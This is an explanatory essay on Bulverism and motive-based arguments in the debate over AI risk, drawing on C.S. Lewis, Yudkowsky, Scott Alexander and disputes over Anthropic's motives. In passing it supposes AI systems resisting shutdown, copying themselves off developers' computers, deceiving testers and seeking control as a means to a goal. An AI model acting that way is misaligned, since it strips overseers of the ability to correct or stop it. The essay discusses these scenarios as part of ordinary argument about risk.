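# Bulverism and motive-based arguments in the AI risk debate

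## What C.S. Lewis meant by Bulverism, and how rationalist writers adopted it

Bulverism is the practice of explaining why someone holds a false view before showing that the view is false. C.S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian apologist, coined the word in the 1940s for a habit he often met in arguments about religion and politics. It is just as easy to find in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People who worry about AI are told that they are frightened, religious or looking for funding, while those who don't worry are told that they are wishful or that their salaries depend on not seeing the danger. These are motive charges, meaning claims that someone holds or voices a view because of a wish, fear, interest or identity. A motive charge may be true or false, and it may or may not matter to the question in dispute.

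Two invented exchanges show the pattern. An engineer argues that a capable AI system might resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Her colleague replies that she has always been an anxious person. An economist argues that AI systems will stay under control because nobody will buy a product that disobeys, and a listener replies that he only wants to feel hopeful about his children's future. Both replies may be accurate, but neither is about whether a system would resist being switched off or whether customers would refuse to buy a disobedient product.

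### Ezekiel Bulver and the bank balance

The essay exists in two versions. The first ran in the magazine *Time and Tide* on 29 March 1941 under the heading "Notes on the Way", according to Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings* (2008). A bibliographical comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* calls it the shorter one. Lewis read the longer version to the Oxford Socratic Club, a university debating society, on 7 February 1944, and the club's *Socratic Digest* printed it that June. Most readers know it from the collection Walter Hooper edited in 1970. Lewis's own prose stops partway through, and the rest is notes by the club's secretary.

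In *God in the Dock*, Lewis promises to write the biography of Ezekiel Bulver, the imaginary inventor of Bulverism. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realizes at once that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". If he simply assumes that his opponent is wrong and explains the error, the world will be at his feet. The joke depends on the father being right (the proposition is in Euclid), because the mother is then explaining a mistake he did not make.

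Lewis also applies the point to wishful thinking, using the example of a bank balance. He does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance, but a friend suspects that he believes this because he wants it to be true. The friend can't settle the question by examining Lewis's state of mind. Some of the things people wish for must be true, Lewis points out, since no universe could contradict everyone's wishes all the time. The friend has to work through the figures himself. If they are correct, discussing Lewis's psychology is a waste of time. If they are wrong, the wish may help explain the mistake, but only after the friend has found it by checking the arithmetic.

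Wishful thinking means believing something more strongly than the evidence allows because one wants it to be true. Examining the believer's mind can at best show that he wants it to be true, so one also has to check the reasoning to learn whether the belief goes beyond the evidence. This is why Lewis's rule is to show that a man is mistaken before explaining how he came to make the mistake.

Lewis adds that either side of a dispute can play Bulver's game. Critics dismissed Christianity because the comfortable parson had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world. Lewis grants that motive, but replies that modern man has every reason to persuade himself that no eternal sanctions stand behind the morality he is rejecting. Both sides would have these improper motives whether or not Christianity was true. He treats capitalists and Communists the same way. He was still making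 the complaint in December 1961, in a letter to the press about capital punishment. He took neither side, but thought that the abolitionists could not state their case "without imputing vile motives to their opponents".

### Causes, reasons and the larger argument

Lewis had Freudians and Marxists in mind. A Freudian, he writes, will tell you that a hundred people think Elizabeth I a great queen because they all have a mother-complex. A Marxist will tell you that the same hundred value freedom because they belong to a class that *laissez-faire* makes prosperous. Lewis asks both whether all thoughts are tainted in this way or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too, since they are also systems of thought. If the taint doesn't make a thought untrue, their opponents' beliefs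 survive along with their own. The debunker can only reply that some thoughts are tainted and others are not, and he then has to examine the reasoning itself to tell which.

Lewis's argument that debunkers undermine their own reasoning works well against someone who dismisses all reasoning as tainted. It works much less well against a limited charge, such as the claim that one executive underrates one danger because of the shares she owns, since the person making that charge can consistently exempt their own reasoning. Against the limited charge, Lewis has to rely on his bank balance example, in which you must check the sums before you can blame an error on wishful thinking.

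Lewis bases the idea on a distinction between causes and reasons. He says that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Ordinary causes are mindless events that can produce many things besides beliefs, while reasons arise from axioms and inferences and affect only beliefs. In the AI risk debate, a bad night's sleep or a stock option would be an ordinary cause of a belief, and a relevant test result would be a reason for it. The Bulverist tries to show that his opponent has only ordinary causes and that he has only reasons.

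Lewis goes further, holding that a belief is worthless if causes alone can explain it. He applies this to human trust in inference. If blind events produced that trust, he argues, nobody knows anything. To the objection that natural selection preserved useful methods of thought, Lewis replies that the step from useful to true is another inference, whose validity the objector has to assume. By the end of the secretary's notes, he has concluded that human reason derives from a supernatural Reason. Smilde thinks this may be the earliest public statement of the "argument from Reason", which Lewis set out more fully in *Miracles* (1947).

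A reader can reject all of that and still accept Lewis's rule. The bank balance example requires only that checking the figures is a better test than examining the accountant, and the case against wholesale debunking requires only consistency. The premise that a complete causal explanation makes a belief worthless is more doubtful. The figure on a pocket calculator has a complete physical explanation, and it is usually right. Lewis might reply that the calculator's designer had reasons, and point to his comparison of the mind to a wireless set, which atmospherics can disturb but which does not originate what it broadcasts. Either way, the premise fits poorly with his own rule, because it would let a Bulverist who had a full causal explanation of a belief dismiss it without checking the arithmetic. The bank example more sensibly suggests that one belief can have both a strong wish and a correct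 calculation behind it.

### Neighbouring fallacies

Several older terms overlap with Lewis's "Bulverism". The table gives invented replies to an imagined researcher who argues that AI systems will soon be able to deceive the people who test them.

| Term | What the speaker does | A reply of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person in place of the argument | "She is arrogant and nobody can work with her." |
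| Genetic fallacy | Judges the claim true or false solely by where it came from | "That idea began in science fiction, so it is false." |
| Poisoning the well | Discredits the person in advance, so that hearers discount what follows | "Before she starts, remember that she sells books about doom." |
| Subject/motive shift | Replaces the question about the claim with one about motives | "What interests me is why she needs this to be true." |
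| Bulverism | Assumes that the claim is false and explains how the person came to believe it | "Frightened people fall for this sort of thing, and she is frightened." |

An ad hominem attack need not explain why anyone holds a belief, and a Bulverist need not be rude. He can sympathise with a researcher while attributing the researcher's belief to fear. The genetic fallacy judges a belief by its origin, whereas a Bulverist assumes the belief is wrong and then explains how someone came to hold it. Listeners often confuse the two because a plausible story about where a belief came from feels like evidence against it. The genetic fallacy can also favour a claim, as when people accept an idea solely because a great physicist had it.

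The concept closest to Bulverism is the subject/motive shift, a term from the philosopher Antony Flew, who attended meetings of Lewis's Socratic Club as an undergraduate. Flew's term covers anyone who changes the subject from a claim to the motives behind it, even if they have no opinion on the claim or privately think it is true. Bulverism is narrower, because the Bulverist has already decided that the claim is false.

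### Yudkowsky's rule and Alexander's sphinx

Rationalist writers adopted the word "Bulverism", though Brenton Dickieson, who writes A Pilgrim in Narnia, judged that it "never stuck". The rationalists are a loose community of writers around the website LessWrong who study errors of reasoning, and many of them worry about AI. One of them, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone. He wrote two entries on Bulverism for Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles.

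Yudkowsky's entry *Bulverism*, which he last edited in June 2016, forbids the practice on the site that hosts it. Before describing what goes wrong in the minds of people who believe X, a writer must discuss why X is wrong or refer readers to a page that does. Yudkowsky classes Bulverism as a kind of poisoning the well, but the fit is loose because poisoning the well means discrediting opponents before they speak, and one can Bulverize an opponent who has already spoken.

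The other entry, on "psychologizing", is more permissive. Psychologizing means speculating about what could have gone wrong in people's minds to make them believe something. Arbital accepts that writers cannot avoid it entirely, because cognitive biases are real and sometimes do explain mistakes. It becomes Bulverism only when it comes before the object-level case, meaning the arguments on the question in dispute. Arbital also requires writers to label it every time. In its model article, about believers in UFOs, the author links to a page arguing that there are no UFOs, says he thinks the page establishes this, and tells unfamiliar readers to go there first, before announcing that he will psychologize. If the label makes an article "less snappy, persuasive, and fun to read", Arbital considers that an intended effect.

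This turns Lewis's rule into a house style and usefully adds a label, which lets readers see where the argument stops and the speculation starts. But the rule only requires the refutation to come first and does little to ensure that it is a good one. A writer can link to a weak refutation, declare the matter settled, and speculate about opponents' motives for ten pages. UFOs are also an easy case, since most of the expected audience already agrees. On a question that divides the audience, readers who doubt the linked page will see everything after it as Bulverism.

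Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger in the same community, helps explain why a site would want its articles to be less fun. In a 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, he arranged disagreements in a pyramid, with one-line "gotchas" low down and good-faith surveys of the evidence well above them. Outside the pyramid he drew a sphinx for "meta-debate", which is discussion of the debate itself instead of the ideas in it. Meta-debate includes arguing about which biases motivate each side, whether someone is a "fanatic", and whether their beliefs are a "religion". His examples from the American gun control debate are the claims that supporters of gun control are just terrified of guns and that senators who oppose it are in the pocket of the National Rifle Association. People in the AI dispute make the same two accusations, that their opponents are motivated by fear or by money.

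Alexander regards meta-debate as an argument about a completely different question, rather than a bad argument for a position, and he thinks it is sometimes worthwhile. For example, people can ask where Donald Trump's support came from without dodging the question of whether he is a good president. But he worries that people enjoy questions of status and norm-breaking too much, so meta-debate will crowd out drier questions wherever it is allowed. He distinguishes meta-debate from plain shaming, which aims to make an opponent seem disreputable. He dislikes the term "ad hominem" because it implies that people who shame have made a logical mistake. He thinks they are deliberately showing bystanders what happens to people who hold the view, so lecturing them on fallacies misses the point.

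He also thinks the sphinx, meta-debate, can guard the debate by warning a scientist that creationists are generally poor debating partners before she spends a week on an essay about radiocarbon dating. Lewis's rule doesn't allow her to judge the people instead of checking their argument, though nobody has time to check every argument. Alexander met this problem himself in August 2022, when he wrote about Neom, the Saudi government's $500 billion plan for a new city. The only reason to take the plan seriously was that the government said it was possible, so to dismiss it he had to explain why a government would waste so much money. He pointed to a megalomaniac king and people too scared to dissent. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Bulverism* reproduces a passage in which he admitted that this was "pretty much the same thing as Bulverism", which he hates. He was weighing the government's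 testimony, whereas Lewis's friend had figures to check.

### Sums and forecasts

Lewis's rule is easier to apply to a bank balance than to most disputes, because the accounts exist, the arithmetic has one answer, and a friend can check it in an afternoon. No such records exist for the claim that the AI systems of the 2030s will escape human control, or for the claim that they won't. People can check parts of each case now or soon, by testing existing systems and scoring short-range forecasts when they come due, but not the outcome that both sides care about most.

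What Slate Star Codex calls operationalizing can help somewhat. The two parties work together to specify exactly what they disagree about, until every part is either a factual question that has an answer, even if nobody knows it, or an open difference of values or intuitions. "AI is dangerous" might become "by 2035 an AI system will have copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control and run there for a month". This clears up misunderstandings, but the parties still have to wait until 2035 to find out who was right.

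Lewis asks for two checks, whether the money is there and whether the working is sound. They are easy to confuse in the bank example because the same work settles both. The second check is the one he describes when he tells readers to find out which systems of thought "break down as arguments", and it is the only one available today for a long-range forecast. A critic who finds a false premise or a bad inference in the case for an AI catastrophe, or in the case against it, has met Lewis's condition, at least for that argument. But two careful people can go over each other's working, find no mistake, and still put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and 40 percent because they give the same premises different weight. Neither has then shown the other to be wrong. They may be very tempted to ask what the other is afraid of, or who pays him, but under Lewis's rule as he wrote it, both would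 have to wait.

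## Deciding whether a speaker's motive bears on the claim

Lewis's rule covers when a critic may explain an error. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust a speaker, which is what most people who hear about AI risk have to do. For them, a speaker's motive can matter before anyone has refuted the claim. They can ask three questions, in order, to find out whether it does. Is the claim about the person or company whose motive is at issue? If not, is the speaker asking to be believed? And has the speaker given an argument the hearer can check?

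### When the claim is about the speaker

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The day before, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

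Anthropic's motives are relevant here because it presents itself as a developer that puts safety first, and a critic who asks whether it really does is addressing that claim directly. Lewis's objection would apply only if the signers had used Anthropic's motives to prove something else, such as that self-improving AI is harmless.

The charges still need evidence, and some are easier to check than others. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center's charge that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Anyone can check this by comparing the two versions of the policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat that July, which makes the charge more plausible and Anthropic less unusual. The charge of self-serving regulation can also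 be checked against a text, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices and that leaked in October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought its terms were bad. Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the bill as a translation of ideas the company had advocated for months.

No document can settle whether Anthropic is trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Both descriptions fit a company that builds powerful systems quickly and talks a great deal about their dangers. The difference would show in how Anthropic behaves when keeping a safety commitment would mean losing money or its lead,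 which is why the dispute over the February revision matters so much.

A defender of Anthropic might answer that some signers stand to gain, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. But the statement is not about Babuschkin, so his motive matters only as far as readers rely on his word. They don't need his word to compare two versions of a policy, though they may reasonably give less weight to his general verdict that Anthropic is unsafe. The signers also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt it. A single interest in AI policy is unlikely to explain both signatures.

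### When the speaker asks to be believed

Testimony is a statement that listeners are asked to believe on the speaker's word. Suppose an engineer says that a new AI model can copy itself off its developer's computers, but she cannot publish the test results. Listeners then have only her word, so her motives affect how much they should trust the claim.

The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would make it if it were false. A hearer multiplies her prior odds by this ratio to get her new odds. In an example with invented numbers, the hearer starts at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7. A disinterested expert would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, a ratio of 4. The new odds are 12 to 7, or about 63 percent. The table repeats the calculation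 for experts with other motives.

| Expert | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Likelihood ratio | Hearer goes from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest in the matter | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 63% |
| Gains if people believe it | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.25 | 35% |
| Would say it regardless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 30% |
| Loses by saying it | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |

A speaker's interest can therefore cancel the value of her testimony as evidence, so that hearing it shouldn't change the hearer's belief. The testimony counts against the claim only if the speaker is more likely to assert the claim when it is false. For example, a failing bank may have to announce that it is solvent, while a sound bank has little reason to. Suppose a speaker would make a statement with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. A hearer who initially gave the statement a 30 percent chance of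 being true should lower that to about 18 percent after hearing it. Anyone who concludes that a claim is false because the speaker profits from making it needs a similar reason to think she would be more likely to make it if it were false.

The same numbers can be used to interpret silence. The expert who gains from the claim would almost always make it, so her silence should lower the hearer's confidence in it from 30 percent to about 8. The expert who loses by speaking often keeps quiet even when the claim is true, so her silence should lower it only to 18. Employees who could lose their jobs by criticizing their company's safety work are in the second expert's position, so their silence should reassure outsiders only modestly.

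Experiments suggest that people can reason this way. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that a proposal must be bad because Hitler favoured it. In two experiments, they calculated how convincing the argument should be from probabilities that the participants had stated. In a third, they supplied frequencies to the participants and based the calculation on those. The participants' ratings matched the calculations well.

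In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students and 199 other adults scientific claims, each paired with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in a claim as much as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest could lower it as much as alleged fraud. Some loss of belief is reasonable when readers have little except the scientist's word. But fraud can make the data worthless, while a conflict of interest usually means only that someone had a reason to slant them, so readers who treat the two alike are giving the conflict too much weight or the fraud too little.

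David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends people who allege bias. He takes a fallacy to be a fairly common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive. He agrees that treating bias as proof that a position is wrong would be a mistake, but argues that people seldom do this in practice. They are warning their hearers to be careful, or questioning someone's standing to be heard. In one of his examples, a fur industry executive attacked Brigitte Bardot's character after she campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt. Press reports attributed no argument to her, only an appeal that drew attention because she was famous, so Hitchcock thinks questioning her standing was relevant.

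Hitchcock's evidence is a handful of examples, and one is awkward for his argument. A climate scientist had shown a slide saying that almost all criticism of climate predictions came from people with much to lose. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the scientist replied that the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". The scientist agreed that the point was to scrutinize the critics' arguments carefully only after Hitchcock suggested this milder reading. An audience that hadn't heard this exchange might well have taken the slide as a reason to think the critics wrong.

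Even if Hitchcock is right about fallacies, Lewis's complaint still holds, because a Bulverist who starts by assuming that the speaker is wrong never offers an inference that a logician could fault.

### When the hearer can check the argument

A speaker's motive matters much less once she has given her reasons. Yudkowsky explained why in a December 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. Before hearing their reasons, a listener gives the geologist's claim a 90 percent probability and the teenager's 10 percent. Once both have presented equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

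Yudkowsky argues that if a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. A hearer who knows only what the expert believes has to guess at the arguments, but once she knows them, she learns little more from the expert's belief. In the ideal case, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument), where the bar means "given". The same reasoning applies to a motive that affects only how far to trust the speaker's word, which is why Lewis's friend should audit the accounts and ignore the accountant's wishes.

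The equation holds only for a hearer who can follow the argument, and even then only approximately. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument left out. A speaker with a stake in the conclusion may also know of such evidence and have a reason not to mention it.

Yudkowsky takes up that problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If he picked those three tosses before seeing any results, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89 percent. If he reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is 6 percent. The hearer has to consider both the report and how he chose what to include.

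Knowing an author's interest helps a reader guess what a report leaves out. A developer's list of the safety tests its model passed may omit the tests it failed, and a campaigner's list of times when AI systems deceived their testers may omit the uneventful trials. Asking how many tests the developer ran, or how many trials it took to produce each alarming result, is more useful than calling the author biased.

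Yudkowsky warns against ignoring unwelcome evidence just because the speaker selected it. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know their own side's best points, so a one-sided case from their opponents gives them no reason to assume that more points exist in their favour. The risk of being misled is greatest for someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side. That person should find an advocate for the other side.

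In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two boxes with different owners, one of whom has hired an advocate to argue that his box holds a diamond. Yudkowsky argues that the advocate's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. dkl9 (2023) objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case for a false claim is hard to build, so a convincing case is still weak evidence for the claim. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post on filtering makes the converse point, that a feeble case from a capable advocate counts against the claim. An AI company with thousands of staff and a great deal to gain should be able to make a good case that its systems are safe. If its best published case is poor, a reader can reasonably become less confident that they are.

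Medical research gives one measure of how much a financial interest can filter evidence. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies that compared drug and medical device trials by who had funded them. Industry-funded trials reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. That is a real difference, but the sponsors' results still depended on the facts. The usual checks on a trial's methods did not explain the gap, and industry trials did better on one of them, blinding. The sponsors' interest may instead have influenced choices that those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare a drug with and which results to publish. Readers of an AI company's safety tests may face the same difficulty, because checking that a test was run well does not show that it was the right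 test to run.

People aim motive charges at beliefs as well as at statements. The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You Just Believe That Because…*, concludes that learning the origin of one's own belief should shake it less often than people suppose. In one well-known case, G.A. Cohen, who studied philosophy at Oxford, noticed that people trained there tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while people trained at Harvard tended to reject it. White thinks Cohen should be troubled mainly because equally able philosophers disagree with him, which he could have learned without studying his own past. Similarly, someone who began to fear AI after moving in with people who feared it has reason to look at why other well-informed people don't. A belief's origin matters more when learning it removes the belief's only support, as when someone discovers that the figure he had been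 repeating was a colleague's guess.

### Whether AI companies talk danger up or down

The best-known financial charge in the AI dispute came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (reported by 404 Media). Sacks replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests. Fortune (2026) explained the charge when Sacks repeated it the following August: fear leads the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and those rules eliminate startups and open-source rivals.

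Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company tries to speak honestly about both risks and benefits. He added that startups were among its most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 he proposed compulsory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities. The exemptions weaken the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small startups, but they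 weaken it less for makers of highly capable open models, who would have to pass the tests.

If Sacks is right about Anthropic's strategy, he has shown something about the company but very little about AI. If Anthropic would issue its warnings whether or not AI is dangerous, they have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a hearer who became more worried because of them should return to her earlier estimate of the risk. She should go lower only if Anthropic would be more likely to warn about a harmless technology than a dangerous one. People do build things they fear when they expect a rival to build them anyway, and leaders of AI companies give this reason, so it doesn't follow that a company that truly feared its product would stop making it rather than warn about it.

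Critics can agree about Anthropic's motives and still disagree completely about how dangerous AI is. The people who signed the November 2026 statement make much the same charge as Sacks, that Anthropic uses talk of safety to win rules that suit it. But many of them think AI is extremely dangerous and want the company to take its own warnings more seriously.

Other critics accuse the companies of playing the danger down. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in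 the public thinking AI is safe.

Anthropic is accused of both exaggerating and minimizing AI risk, and it could be doing both to different audiences. It might benefit from alarming lawmakers and reassuring customers, so a hearer has to ask which interest applies to a particular statement. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over risks that a company failed to disclose, which gives it a reason to list even remote ones, so this warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. A company's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest with that audience, for example when it tells customers that its newest product failed a safety test. Scoring past forecasts by Anthropic's leaders against what happened would also help measure their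 reliability.

Academics make the financial charge too. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that institutes sympathetic to the companies help the industry spread speculation about AI, and traces some of that speculation to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". But he also makes an argument that readers can assess without knowing who funds either side. He sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, which he takes the philosopher Nick Bostrom to suggest. The usual reply is that a system could seek control merely as a means to its goal.

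People worried about AI risk often cite Geoffrey Hinton as someone who spoke against his own interest. Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He gave up a senior post, and his warnings reflected badly on his life's work. But he was 75, and once he had left he had much less to lose by speaking. He is therefore closer to the disinterested expert in the table than to the one who loses by speaking, and a disinterested expert's word still deserves a good deal of weight. Hinton has also explained why he is worried, and his resignation adds little evidence for people who can follow his reasons.

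Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) describes a more recent case, that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before it went public. Leaving then may have cost him a lot of money, depending on the shares he already held. However, reporters cover the researcher who quits in alarm and not the colleagues who stay, so the public sees a filtered sample. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If one in a thousand would resign in alarm even from a company whose work was safe, that would be about five people. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger, but many resignations among the people who run the safety tests would be much stronger evidence.

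## Checking whether the alleged motive is real

Before a hearer discounts a speaker's claim because of a motive, she needs to know that the speaker has that motive. Financial motives are often easy to trace, because companies publish accounts and share ownership is a matter of fact. Fears, wishes and childhood injuries leave no such records, so people usually infer them from what an opponent believes and how he talks, and they often do it badly.

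Reeder and colleagues (2005), in *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, found that people who opposed the Iraq war saw more selfish motives behind it than its supporters did. The same bias appeared when people judged ordinary citizens' motives for their views on the war, and on issues such as abortion and gay marriage. It appeared mainly among people highly involved in the issue, as most people who argue about AI in public are. The studies don't show who was right about any particular motive, but judgments that depend on the judge's own opinion can't all be accurate. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* cites a similar finding that Democrats and Republicans each wrongly assume that love motivates their own side and hate motivates the other.

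A person can check a charge about someone's motives in at least four ways before making it. She can try the same reasoning on a belief that everyone knows is true, or work out what pattern the motive would produce and look for it. She can also compare people who have the motive with people who don't, or name a future observation that would count against the charge.

### Chiang, capitalism and black holes

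In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote an essay for BuzzFeed about why technologists fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”* quotes his opening example, which came from Elon Musk. An AI told to pick strawberries might destroy civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this sounded absurd to most people, and suggested that technologists might believe it because they were used to Silicon Valley companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors. He allowed that the fears were "probably genuine", but thought they reflected technologists' inability "to conceive of moderation as a virtue" rather than a real threat.

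Psychologists call this projection, which means attributing one's own traits to others. In his 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander replied that the same method can "explain" belief in things that certainly exist. In his parody, star physicists like Einstein imagined black holes because they themselves suck up university resources that should go to the humanities. Nuclear physicists, in the same parody, believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, which began with Enrico Fermi's discoveries about atoms and ended with the bombing of two Japanese cities. He also has Watson and Crick picturing DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

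Anyone can find such a resemblance as easily for a true belief as for a false one, so it is almost no evidence either way. Chiang's story could still be correct, and some technologists may well imagine that AI will behave like their own companies. But he would need evidence beyond the resemblance, such as a finding that founders who run ruthless companies fear AI more than founders who run cautious ones.

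Alexander had seen the same mistake in psychiatry, where it can do harm. A patient says she thinks her husband hates their children. An overconfident therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself and is more comfortable imagining that her husband does, but the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

He also disputed Chiang's history. He said the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. This is good evidence against the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear by imagining AI as a version of itself. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the fear caught on there because it felt familiar, but that claim wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken.

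One of Alexander's readers, who posts as Sniffnoy, complained that he had not answered Chiang on the object level, so a newcomer would finish both pieces without learning why an AI might behave as people fear. Alexander replied that he would do so if Chiang got around to making an object-level argument, and linked to his own list of questions and answers on superintelligence. Sniffnoy pointed out that Chiang had already made one when he wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. Another reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there was little reason to expect most of them to be safe to live with. Alexander's post would have been stronger if he had included this exchange, which was about AI and took only a few lines.

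The other objection, from a reader called komponisto, was that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. On this reading, Chiang was saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which is not an argument against AI being dangerous. This reading fits most of the essay. But Chiang also said what the fears reflect if not a real threat, and Alexander's reply addressed that part.

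Critics of AI companies can also apply this check to their own reasoning. Suppose someone says that AI developers believe their systems are safe only because their salaries depend on it. Aircraft engineers are also paid by an industry that needs the public to feel safe, and flying is very safe.

### Predicting AI just in time

Some accusations about motive imply a pattern that anyone can look for. One of the oldest is that people who predict the singularity, a point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, hope it will save them from death. In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict favourable technologies will arrive at the last moment they could still expect to be alive.

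The law is partly named after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, which relies on Kelly's second-hand account, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. She plotted these dates against the years the predictors would turn seventy, and the two matched for every predictor. Kelly reported that nobody had kept the data.

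Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Their database had 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that year with the year the predictor expected human-level AI. If the law were right, the two years should have been close in most cases. They were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22 percent.

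If the predicted dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death, about 17 percent would land in that window by luck, so 22 percent isn't much of an excess. AI Impacts later checked a newer version of the data in another way. Under the law, a seventy-year-old should expect AI much sooner than a forty-year-old, because he has less time left. The correlation between age and predicted years until AI should then be strongly negative, but it was -0.017, which is practically zero.

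Armstrong and Sotala found some support for a different suspicion, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. A predictor who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something relevant, but will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, which the paper called weak evidence. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later traced the paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like other people's, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their test of the Maes-Garreau law didn't depend on separating experts from everyone else, so the error casts less doubt on it than on the count of experts' dates.

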